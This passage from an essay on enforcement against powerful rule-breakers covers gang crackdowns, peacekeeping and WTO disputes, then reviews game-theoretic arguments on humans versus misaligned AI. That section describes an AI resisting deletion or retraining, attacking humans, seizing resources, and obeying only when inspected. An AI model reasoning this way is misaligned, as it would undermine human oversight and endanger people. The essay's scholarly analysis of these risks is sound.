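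By the middle of 2025 the police and army had detained more than 85,000 people, about 1.4 per cent of the population. The government counted 114 homicides in 2024, or 1.9 per 100,000. The official count leaves out people the police kill in confrontations, so it somewhat understates the total, but journalists and human-rights groups agree that killings and extortion have fallen enormously.

Many of the detainees had nothing to do with gangs. Bukele himself said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran organisation Cristosal have documented torture, as well as arrests based on anonymous tips or tattoos. By mid-2024, Cristosal had counted 261 deaths in custody. A 2023 law allows courts to try as many as 900 defendants together.

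The Salvadoran army was probably always strong enough to beat the gangs in open battle. The gangs were poor by the standards of Mexican cartels and had few heavy weapons. Their protection came from witnesses' fear of testifying, their ability to kill civilians in revenge, and the legal requirement to prove what each member had done. Once the government dropped that requirement, it could arrest members faster than the gangs could organise a response, which also solved the problem of enforcement swamping described earlier. This made punishment certain for the guilty, but the government also punished large numbers of innocent people.

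This may also explain why an unconditional crackdown worked in El Salvador after failing in Mexico. The traffickers Lessing studied could retaliate against the police for a crackdown, whereas most Salvadoran gang members could only surrender or run. Given the timing, the arrests probably caused much of the drop after 2022. The larger, earlier drop came before the arrests and so must have had other causes, possibly including the alleged truce.

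Other governments have copied parts of the policy with less success, so anyone who looks only at El Salvador will overestimate how well it works. Honduras declared a state of exception in December 2022, but homicides fell much less there. Ecuador's president declared an armed conflict with the country's gangs in January 2024, but the first half of 2025 was the most violent on record there.

The commitment models also predicted that an enforcer nobody can resist would struggle to commit to restraint. In 2021, Bukele's allies in the legislature replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges allowed him to run for re-election despite a constitutional ban. In July 2025, the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Salvadorans who no longer fear the gangs still have few ways to protect themselves from the police.

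### Guarantees for civil-war settlements

A government that cannot crush an armed rival may try to make peace with it, but the two sides then face the commitment problem from the amnesty example. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter argued that enemies in a civil war often agree on terms but cannot make it safe to carry them out. States that end a war with each other can keep their armies and withdraw behind a border, whereas the two sides in a civil war have to merge into one state with one army.

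Walter found that about 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. When an outside power promised to protect the parties to a civil war while they disarmed, negotiations always succeeded, whatever the two sides had been fighting about. Without such a guarantee, negotiations usually failed.

She worked from a list of 41 civil wars in the period rather than picking out famous successes. But 20 per cent of 41 is only about eight settlements, so a few different cases would change the result a good deal. The guarantees were also not assigned at random. An outside power may offer its soldiers only when it thinks a deal is likely to hold, and parties who sincerely want peace are more likely to accept foreign troops. Guarantees would then partly result from good prospects for peace, as well as improving them.

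Two peace agreements from the early 1990s count against Walter's claim that settlements always succeed when a third party guarantees them. In 1991 the Angolan government and the rebel movement UNITA signed an agreement, which a small United Nations mission observed, but war resumed after the election of 1992. Rwanda's government and the rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front signed the Arusha Accords in 1993, and the UN sent about 2,500 peacekeepers. When the genocide began in April 1994, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council cut the mission to 270 people. The organisers of the genocide had learned that killing a few peacekeepers was enough to make most of the guarantors leave. Walter could reply that neither mission was a real guarantee, because neither had the will or the troops to enforce the terms. That reply is reasonable,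 but the theory becomes harder to test if one can judge the strength of a guarantee only by whether the peace held.

Later researchers have also questioned whether outside force is essential. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied negotiated settlements from 1945 to 1998 and found that peace lasted longer when the agreement divided power in more ways, such as giving both sides army posts as well as seats in government. A rebel commander who keeps his troops inside a joint army has less need for a foreign protector. Myerson's ruler similarly makes his promises credible by leaving his captains able to overthrow him. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires between states were more likely to break down when third parties had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. Their evidence comes from interstate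 wars, but their explanation could also apply to civil wars. If outsiders stop a war before the two sides agree on who would win it, the agreement depends on the outsiders' pressure and loses its basis once their attention shifts.

### Peacekeepers weaker than the armies they watch

Most peacekeeping missions could not defeat the armies whose ceasefires they supervise. Many carry only light weapons and may use them only in self-defence. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna compared ceasefires in civil wars with and without peacekeepers from the end of the Cold War to 1999. She estimated that the presence of peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than half, which suggests that enforcement does not always require superior force.

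Fortna first checked whether peacekeepers only go where peace is easy to keep. She found that they tend to be sent to harder cases, such as those where the rebels are strong and nobody has won a clear victory. A simple comparison of conflicts with and without peacekeepers would therefore underestimate the benefit of peacekeeping. She also controlled for other influences on how long peace lasts. But such controls cannot include everything, and Security Council diplomats may know things about leaders' intentions that are not in any dataset.

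Her most surprising finding is that missions which depended on the parties' consent did about as well as those with a mandate to use force. To find out why, she interviewed former fighters and government officials in Mozambique and Sierra Leone, which had peacekeepers, and in Bangladesh, where a conflict in the Chittagong Hill Tracts ended without them. She proposed four ways a weak mission can help.

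- It can change what the parties gain from peace and war. In Mozambique, a UN fund helped the rebel movement Renamo turn itself into a political party, and its leaders stood to lose this money if they went back to fighting.
- It can reduce fear. Each side has more reason to believe that the other is disarming if a neutral party is counting the weapons.
- It can stop accidents from escalating. When somebody shoots across a ceasefire line, peacekeepers can find out what happened before the other side retaliates.
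- It can prevent a government from shutting its former enemies out of politics, by supervising elections and the police.

Only the first of these resembles punishment, and it relies more on money than on soldiers. The others work by changing what each side knows or expects. In the models' terms, a mission makes a self-enforcing agreement possible between parties who would each keep the peace if they trusted the other to keep it. It can do little about a party that prefers war. In May 2000 the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. British troops intervened, and the UN more than doubled its original force before the war ended in 2002.

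Fortna's result is therefore compatible with research in which larger missions do better. In *Beyond Keeping Peace*, Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2014) found that deploying more armed UN troops during civil wars in Africa was associated with fewer battle deaths. They studied ongoing wars, while Fortna studied ceasefires, and stopping people from fighting plausibly takes more force than reassuring people who have already stopped.

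### Antigua against the United States

Trade agreements offer a test of enforcement without military force. The World Trade Organization (WTO) can rule on disputes but cannot force governments to comply, so a government that wins a case can do little more than withdraw trade benefits from the loser. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained that American laws against online gambling shut out its betting companies. The United States had promised in an earlier agreement to open its market for recreational services, and the WTO ruled in 2005 that this promise covered gambling. The United States argued that it was protecting public morals. The WTO accepted that such laws could serve that purpose but objected to how the United States applied them, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet.

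The United States did not change its laws to comply. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling, and it negotiated compensation with the European Union and several other members. That December, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which the American economy then produced in less than a minute. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion a year, and the United States had proposed $500,000. The arbitrators based their figure on the assumption that the United States could have complied by opening only its market for bets on horse races.

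Even that amount was hard to collect. Countries normally retaliate with a tariff on the other country's goods, but Antigua buys many of its necessities from the United States, so a tariff would have raised prices for Antiguans and barely affected American exporters. The arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead, up to a value of $21 million a year. It could, for example, let a local company sell American films and software without paying the owners. But Antigua could not easily export the copies, because other countries would still protect the copyrights, and somebody would have to work out what the copies were worth. American officials also warned that "government-authorized piracy" would discourage foreign investment and make a settlement less likely.

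The WTO gave its formal authorisation only in January 2013, after Antigua had spent years trying to negotiate. More than ten years later, Antigua still had not used it or reached a settlement. The dispute shows the effect that Nikiforakis found in the laboratory, where people hesitated to punish someone who could retaliate. Antigua's economy depends on American tourists and investors, so it had much more to lose than to gain from a quarrel.

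Equal partners have had better results. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on foreign steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, many of them from states important to the next election, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. He said they had served their purpose, so the threat may not have been decisive, but the timing suggests it was.

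These two cases are opposite extremes, and I don't expect most disputes to resemble either. Governments comply with most adverse rulings without retaliation, and many disputes never reach a ruling. Antigua did not punish the United States because it was weak, but its weakness only partly explains why the United States refused to comply. Gambling was a sensitive subject in Congress, and opening the market would have been politically difficult whoever had complained. The enforcement system has also proved vulnerable to its strongest members. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost the ability to hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

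### Outcasting

Antigua had to punish the United States alone, but *Outcasting*, by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro (2011), describes a way of enforcing rules that can draw on a whole community. Outcasting means denying a violator the benefits of cooperation and membership, which can be done without attacking him or entering his territory. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that legal systems have often left enforcement to people outside any government, and that enforcement need not involve physical force. This is their answer to sceptics who say that international law is not really law because it has no police.

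Their historical examples include the medieval Church, which excommunicated people, and medieval Iceland, which had courts and written laws but no executive. An Icelander who won a case had to carry out the judgment with the help of his friends. If the loser ignored it, the court could declare him an outlaw. The law then stopped protecting him, so anyone could kill him without paying compensation.

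A modern example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members may not trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined. This gives each country a reason to join, which grows stronger as more countries do. Every country eventually joined. The trade ban is the boycott from Hadfield and Weingast's model applied to countries, and the treaty defines what counts as a wrong, as village elders do in the model.

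Hathaway and Shapiro chose their examples to show that outcasting exists and takes many forms, so the examples don't show how often it succeeds. Other causes also contributed to the best outcomes. For example, chemical companies found affordable substitutes for the ozone-depleting gases, which made compliance much easier. Outcasting also works only when members can withhold a benefit. Members can't exclude a country that keeps polluting the atmosphere from cleaner air, so the treaty needed trade restrictions.

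Collective exclusion suits many weak enforcers facing one strong violator, provided that the violator needs them. But if excluding a large economy harms the other members more than the violation does, they will be tempted to leave enforcement to others. Under WTO rules, only the injured country may retaliate. Antigua could have had much more leverage in its online gambling dispute with the United States if every member had been entitled to withdraw benefits, but few of them would have started a trade war over the issue.

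Iceland's system eventually failed. Its courts had relied on many chieftains of roughly similar strength, and people could choose which one to follow. By the thirteenth century a few families had taken over most of the chieftaincies, and a man with enough armed followers could ignore a sentence of outlawry. The families fought one another for decades, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the king of Norway.

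## Arguments about AI systems that match or exceed the state

The Icelandic courts failed when a few chieftains became too strong to outlaw. Governments could face a similar problem if AI systems became strong enough to resist them. No AI system has yet rivalled a state in strength, so arguments about what would happen rest on models and on analogies with people.

The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems into three levels of power. People can reliably control low-power systems, whatever their goals. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems have roughly human-level abilities, with wide margins in both directions. They have some chance of escaping human control, but an open conflict could destroy them. Moderate power is therefore a kind of near parity, and it is the only level at which Salib and Goldstein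 think law can do much to prevent a catastrophe.

The argument concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals people do not want, and assumes that these systems can plan ahead and predict how people will react. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system cannot achieve its own goals once the company has deleted or retrained it, so it has reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, so the system has reason to disable them too. The company gets most of the benefit of replacing the system, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

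Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with the following payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A human attack includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the fishing agreement, except that the side that loses a fight cannot play another round.

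Salib and Goldstein invented the payoffs in their model, and they acknowledge that other plausible payoffs would produce a different game. They also treat all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Their most questionable assumption is probably that neither side can make a limited attack, because a weakened opponent would recover and strike back. Companies routinely retire software without trying to destroy everything that might oppose the decision, and a system that cared little about being replaced would have no reason to start a war over it.

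### Threats, protections and promises

Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment, a government's normal response to dangerous behaviour, would not deter an AI system that already expects to be shut down. Suppose a system values achieving its goal at 100. If it obeys, there is a nine-in-ten chance that its owner will replace it anyway, so obedience is worth 10. If it rebels, it has a one-in-five chance of escaping, so rebellion is worth 20. A fine for failed rebellion would not change its choice, because a system that failed would be deleted and have nothing left for the fine to take. But if obedience reliably earned the system computing time worth 30, it would obey, and a court could then threaten to take the computing time away.

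In the deterrence inequality, the sanction s is the difference between a violator's payoff from complying and its payoff after being punished. If a system would be deleted whether or not it rebelled, s is close to zero, so even an enforcer that detected and defeated every rebellion could not deter it.

Another possibility is to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for example with a law against deleting them. In one version of the model with such a law, a system that humans exploit obeys because it gets 1,500 from obeying and only 1,000 from fighting, and the humans get 3,500. But the humans have to keep exploiting it, because a system they left alone would get 5,000 from attacking and only 3,000 from keeping the peace.

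This peace is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no law of this kind could prevent a conflict. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and the humans would need more than 3,000 to exploit it rather than leave it alone, but there would be only 3,999 to divide. Anything the law gives the AI also comes out of the humans' share, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep the law.

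The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, a problem they share with Fearon's gunslingers. If the AI broke the contract and won, there would be no courts left to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. If the humans broke it, they would have deleted the AI that could have sued them. More generally, Salib and Goldstein argue that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce its promises.

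### Many small contracts

Courts can enforce smaller bargains. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either party could sue if the other failed to deliver. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. The contracts would be useless without the other two rights. A system that could not own property would lose its earnings, and if it could not sue for damage, the other party could freely destroy it, which would make any offer closer to a threat.

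In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A party that attacks ends all trade and gets at most 5,000. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Unlike protection from deletion, trade makes both sides richer, so humans have their own reason to keep respecting the AI's rights.

This count ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the parties are very patient. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor from one trade to the next. That exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. A yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough if the parties trade daily, but hardly anyone would be patient enough if they traded once a year.

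The model also assumes that a party that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it earned from trade beforehand, but in reality it might keep those earnings as well. The article's appendix gives a three-round version in which each round of trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. If earlier earnings were safe, a party in the last round would gain 10 by attacking and only 4 by trading. Expecting this, the parties would stop cooperating in earlier rounds too. Salib and Goldstein do say that their result needs a game with no known last round. Even then, peace depends on future trade, so a long history of honest dealing doesn't guarantee peace if one side stops needing the other.

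The article cites two pieces of evidence that commerce reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both results concern people of roughly equal ability. A less encouraging example in the article is the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize their assets, and continued even though this ruined much of the country's trade. The merchants were worth more to Portugal as trading partners, but the Inquisition kept what it took and did not bear most of the loss.

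### Whether law would matter, and how to keep a balance

Salib and Goldstein consider two versions of the objection that, if peace benefits the two sides so much, they might reach it without any change in the law. Realists in international relations hold that states follow international law only when they already wish to. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes by informal norms, largely ignoring the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that an economy full of AI systems would be nothing like a small community, and that companies, judges and police officers mostly follow the law. Even a judge who privately thought it wise to enforce an AI's contract would be unlikely to do so against the statute.

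Even with contracts, mutual attack remains stable, because neither side wants to be trading when the other strikes. The law can help by making each side expect the other to trade, as in the focal-point models. The more trade is worth, the less reassurance they need. With the payoffs above, if lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a party should trade when it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below one-half. That threshold rises to ten in eleven if trade is worth 15,000 and falls to one in eleven if it is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while humans could still dominate them, because giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign of good intentions.

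AI systems might use their earnings to become powerful enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights increase this danger only if they enable a moderate-power system to become a high-power one. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI system could not invest in weapons or buy political influence, and it could improve its own abilities only under human oversight. It would have to record how it used its computing power and share copies of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system to escape control, since the violation might cause no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the rights to copy themselves freely and to keep their affairs private.

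These duties are hardest to enforce when they matter most, because a court can fine a system that has secretly made itself slightly more capable but not one that has become too strong to punish. The scheme therefore depends on catching violations early, and systems that can hide them better than inspectors can find them would have an advantage.

Humans could also try to keep war destructive enough that an AI would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to end up with 40 per cent, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI instead has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it expects 76 per cent, which leaves little to offer humans. But if humans had a mechanism that would wreck the world's production of advanced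 chips if they lost, and this raised the destruction to 60 per cent, the AI could expect only 38 per cent. Salib and Goldstein note that humans might lose relatively little from this threat, since most ordinary computing does not need such chips. However, the mechanism would have to survive an attack by the AI, and people would have to keep terrorists and careless officials away from it.

### Thompson's four cases

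Salib and Goldstein doubt that any bargain is possible with an AI system that has nothing to fear from humans and no need for them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. He imagines a system that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants something humans own, such as zinc for making paperclips, and can buy or steal it. Thompson then removes humanity's defences from the scenario one at a time.

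In Thompson's first case, humans can still punish the AI. They will do so if they would lose more from the theft than from punishing it, and the AI, knowing this, will buy the zinc. If humans would lose 5 by punishing, they can credibly threaten to punish a theft that loses them 8 but not one that loses them 3. Thompson compares the thefts that go unpunished to the petty crime that every society tolerates. A thief could exploit this by stealing a large amount in pieces worth 3 each. Humans would then have to treat the series as a single offence, or punish early thefts at a loss to protect their reputation.

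In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other territories. If it takes everything, people will move their production to a rival. It can avoid this by "skimming", which means taking only part of what they produce. It skims if

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is the AI's gain in the period when it takes everything, T is its gain per period from skimming, and s is its gain per period after people have left. As before, d is its discount factor, but the other letters no longer mean what they did in the fishing agreement. The right-hand side is the immediate gain from taking everything, and the left-hand side is next period's discounted loss.

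Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI skims if d is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If d is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190 (100 now and 90 later), so the AI skims. If d is 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

The rivals protect people only if they would treat refugees better. Thompson assumes they would, perhaps because they want less zinc or are more benevolent. He also assumes people can leave and take much of their productive capacity with them. But a farmer can't take his land, and a group of AI systems might agree to return anyone who fled.

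In the third case, people have nowhere to go because one AI rules everywhere or the rivals have joined forces. Thompson borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) asked why people might prefer a settled bandit to roving ones. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A settled bandit who keeps other thieves away can collect again next year, so he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, whose subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson called the ruler's stake in his subjects' productivity an "encompassing interest".

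The AI would tax rather than confiscate under the same condition as before, except that s is now low because people stop producing instead of because they leave. Thompson thinks a superintelligent system would probably meet this condition, since a system with backups has no natural lifespan and should care a great deal about the future. He warns that trying to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could therefore backfire. An AI might also limit its own taxing power to encourage people to produce more, as some kings did. But if the AI broke its word, nobody could remove it the way Parliament could remove an English king.

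People can escape confiscation and still be much worse off. Suppose they would produce 100 without taxes and reduce their output by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A ruler who takes 50 per cent collects 25 and leaves them 25, a quarter of what they would otherwise have. Thompson accepts that enslavement fits his third case too. He argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they increased output, but this offers little to people who could never produce much.

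In the last case, the AI will have only one chance to take from humans, so it has no long-term stake in them. Thompson draws here on the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to produce it. It does this if the discounted value of trade is at least the value of ignoring them. If trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 6, it pays as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.6. Otherwise people stay poor, but the AI leaves them alone.

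This works only if the AI cannot force people to produce. A system that could threaten individual workers would not need to pay them, as Colombian traffickers showed with "silver or lead" (a bribe or a bullet). The model also assumes that an AI would rather leave people alone than take what little they have. That is plausible if the AI wants a few tons of zinc, but less so if it wants the land they live on.

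Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither credibly punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. His models support this conclusion only for an AI that wants what humans will produce.

### Property as a rule among the strong

Other arguments do not depend on humans producing anything. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, that people should worry less about what future robots value and more about whether the robots obey a law that both sides accept. He compared the position of humans in the later stages of a world with far more capable robots to that of retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country whose residents respect property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law to keep the peace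 among themselves and with humans.

One reply is that retirees have protections humans might lack. Workers expect to grow old, many have elderly parents, and retirees can vote. AI systems would not expect to become human. They might also keep the peace among themselves with a law that left humans out, and their obeying that law would not help humans.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi responds to the second part of this reply by arguing that property rights are a focal point. He says nobody wants to live where the strong may seize whatever they can, because anyone who robs others could later be robbed, and because people stop investing. His main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they don't take Alaska's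 wealth mainly because doing so would destroy confidence in everybody's property. He also points to the economic collapse in Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned food.

Assadi argues that if AI systems owned property under the same law as humans, each would have reason to fear a precedent for confiscation. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he thinks this could protect humans even after their labour had become worthless. He also thinks AI property rights would encourage companies to build better-behaved systems, since a system that owned its wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to.

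A weakness of his examples is that confiscating one group's property need not make others fear for their own. The American government took Japanese Americans' property during the Second World War, and other Americans did not conclude that theirs was next. Myerson noticed that courtiers likewise keep trusting a ruler who cheats people they regard as alien. Confiscation frightens only those who think they could be next. Alaskans are hard to separate from other Americans, many of whom have relatives or investments in Alaska, but humans and AI systems would be easy to tell apart.

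### Whether AI systems could exclude humans

Assadi recognises that AI systems might settle on a different rule and considers three: property for a single superintelligent system, property for all who are exceptionally good at coordinating, and property for AI systems only.

The first case would require one system to leap ahead of everyone else, leaving it with no fellow owners to alarm. Assadi thinks this could happen if AI research by AI systems became fast enough to be self-reinforcing, and he gives that a 5 to 10 per cent chance. He reasons that past progress relied on ever more chips and data, which a sudden burst of self-improvement could not supply. He also expects people and AI systems to work together for a long period, because AI systems already surpass people at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy. These are one writer's rough estimates, and AI systems' mix of abilities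 is changing quickly. If his estimates are wrong, the argument fails in the case people most fear.

The second candidate would need AI systems to cooperate much better than people do. Some writers expect them to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so inspecting one would not reveal everything it will do. Two AI systems could build a third, which he calls a "treaty bot", to enforce their agreement, but either might hide a flaw in it. He also notes that bargains fail even between perfectly rational parties when they have private information or cannot commit, so intelligence alone would not remove the problem.

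But AI systems could exclude humans without perfect coordination. They would only need to agree on who counts as an owner, and "AI systems only" is a simple rule. European colonists often quarrelled among themselves and still took land from people outside their legal systems. Assadi answers that most differences between groups don't lead to war, and that coalitions may mix humans and AI systems. His example is a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon although it is far better organised. The example is unconvincing because the police and the courts protect the seller, and both are stronger than Amazon.

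Assadi's history of the Cherokees is more useful. They adopted settled farming under Thomas Jefferson's policy and made treaties with the federal government, but Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them from their land. Assadi attributes this to racism and to the government's inability to keep white settlers out, and he argues that it was a mistake even for the Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. If he is right, a shared interest in secure property does not protect the weak when the strong are prejudiced or cannot control their own members. His clearest case of total expropriation that benefited the expropriators is Tasmania, where colonists suddenly met people with very simple technology and no central authority to negotiate with.

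He concludes that humans are safest if many kinds of AI system develop gradually and join mixed organisations. A system with investments in human companies, human customers and a human landlord would lose something in a general confiscation. He also warns that denying all AI systems rights would give them a common cause. Whether these ties would hold depends partly on the number and variety of AI systems, since a million copies of one system may have little reason to fear one another.

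### What humans could sell if energy were scarce

Thompson's models and the contract argument both depend on humans having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade depends on what each party gives up to do a job. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, although the accountant takes twice as long, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

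AI systems can copy themselves, so they may not be short of time, but they could be short of chips. If an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible controls a robot to repair its servers, it uses computing time that it could have spent on primes. It would do better to pay a human in food or medicine for the repairs, however clever it becomes.

The argument fails if the scarce input is energy, as Salib and Goldstein admit. Suppose a repair takes a robot 2 units of energy, and keeping a human alive to do it takes 5. The AI then loses 3 units by hiring the human, and the loss is worse when energy is more valuable. Salib and Goldstein think such an AI would be better off seizing the power supply and leaving humans to starve. They hope that a very capable AI would invent new sources of energy and end up short of chips instead. That could happen, but it isn't guaranteed, and there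 might be a dangerous period before it does.

More fundamentally, comparative advantage shows that two parties gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger gains more by trading than by taking everything. The accountant keeps her office because the law protects it, whatever her hourly rate. Showing that an AI would prefer trade to conquest requires comparing the value of future human work with the value of the land, energy and materials that humans use.

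In Thompson's inequality, this comparison depends on s, the AI's income after it has taken everything. With S at 100 and T at 40, raising s from 10 to 25 increases the discount factor, or patience, the AI needs from 0.67 to 0.8. If s reaches 40, no discount factor below 1 is enough. An AI that can replace human workers with machines may get more from the same resources without people, so s could easily exceed T.

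Patience can then make an AI more likely to attack. Suppose that conquest uses up resources, so the AI gets only 20 in the first period but 50 in each later period, while taxing people would bring in 40 every period. It attacks if its discount factor is above 0.67, because the later gains then outweigh the initial loss. Long-term interests can restrain a strong party, as Thompson argues, but only while it expects the weaker party to remain useful. A much stronger party may not value future human output at all. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to stop, but they could do so only if they owned something it wanted.

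### When AI power grows quickly

A bargain that suits both sides now may not suit them after one grows much stronger. Salib and Goldstein see this as a serious problem for laws that only protect AI systems, since humans would be tempted to attack while they still could. They think trade avoids the problem because it makes both sides richer.

The model of shifting power suggests that trade reduces the incentive to attack but does not remove it. In the earlier example, a declining side with a 90 per cent chance of winning would attack rather than let its chance fall below 87 per cent in one period. If humans are the declining side, and trade makes the peacetime pie 50 per cent larger but the AI sets the terms after the shift and keeps the gains, humans would still attack rather than let their chance fall below 81 per cent. If they could count on half of those gains in every later period, the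 threshold would drop to about 56 per cent. The size of the gains matters less than whether the AI will share them later, which it has trouble credibly promising.

Slower growth would help, since humans would be less tempted at each step and would have time to see whether the AI was keeping its word. The duty not to self-improve without oversight is therefore central to the contract proposal. But that duty binds only the AI systems, while much of their growing power would come from companies and governments competing to build better ones. Even if an AI kept every contract, humans could still build a much stronger successor that had made no promises.

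### AI that obeys the law without fear

All these schemes take the AI's goals as given and try to make obedience serve those goals. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose instead that developers train AI agents to refuse illegal actions. They contrast these agents with AI "henchmen", which do whatever their owners want and do not fear prison. They argue that today's systems can read and interpret ordinary legal texts, so programmers need not translate the law into code. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues consider obedience to the law most important in high-stakes settings such as government.

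A reliably obedient agent would not need an enforcer stronger than itself. Even if only some agents were reliable, the others would be easier to police, just as Hart's willing cooperators make ordinary law easier to enforce. In the earlier example of enforcement swamping, breaking the rule was worthwhile only if at least 67 of the 100 people did it. If 34 of them would never break the rule, the other 66 could not overwhelm the enforcer, and full compliance would be the only stable outcome.

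The proposal assumes that training works, which people who worry about misalignment doubt. An agent might obey whenever it expected inspection and otherwise follow its own goals. Failures could also be highly correlated. Developers may run thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy would break the law in some unusual situation, the others probably would too. Instead of 34 reliable agents, the example would then have either 100 or none.

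A law-following agent also needs to know whose law to follow. Legislatures change laws, courts disagree about them, and a very persuasive system could get the law changed without breaking it. Salib and Goldstein want the law to fine AI systems and restrict their activities, rather than rely on internal motivation alone. Training reduces the number of violations, and penalties can address some of those that remain. But penalties don't work against a system too strong to punish, and failed training would be most dangerous in such a system.

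### Police with their own AI systems

Governments facing powerful AI systems could use other AI systems to detect violations, trace the culprits, defend computer networks and shut down rogue copies. The strength ratio would then be between the government's systems and the violator's, rather than between people and machines. If the police had many systems as good as the violator's, they might keep the kind of advantage over each violator that human police have today.

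This solution requires police systems that people can trust. Police systems much weaker than the systems they watch may miss violations or lose confrontations, while equally strong ones could be equally dangerous and might side with the violators. Kinship gives honeybees a reason to police one another, but nobody has found a comparable reason for an AI system to prefer human owners to its fellow systems.

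Using several police systems helps only if they fail independently. Suppose a government has ten, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being untrustworthy. If they fail independently, the chance that at least half are untrustworthy is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten are copies of one model, the chance that all of them are untrustworthy is 1 in 20. A government could buy systems from different developers, but the developers may have used similar training data and methods, so the risk is probably between these two figures.

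Reliable police systems would create another danger, because they might obey the wrong people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI systems to seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Unlike Myerson's ruler, a ruler whose police were machines would have no captains who could desert him, and no officials who could act together to refuse his orders. Training the machines to refuse illegal orders could provide some of the same protection, but only if the ruler could not retrain them or rewrite the law.

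### Governing much more capable minds

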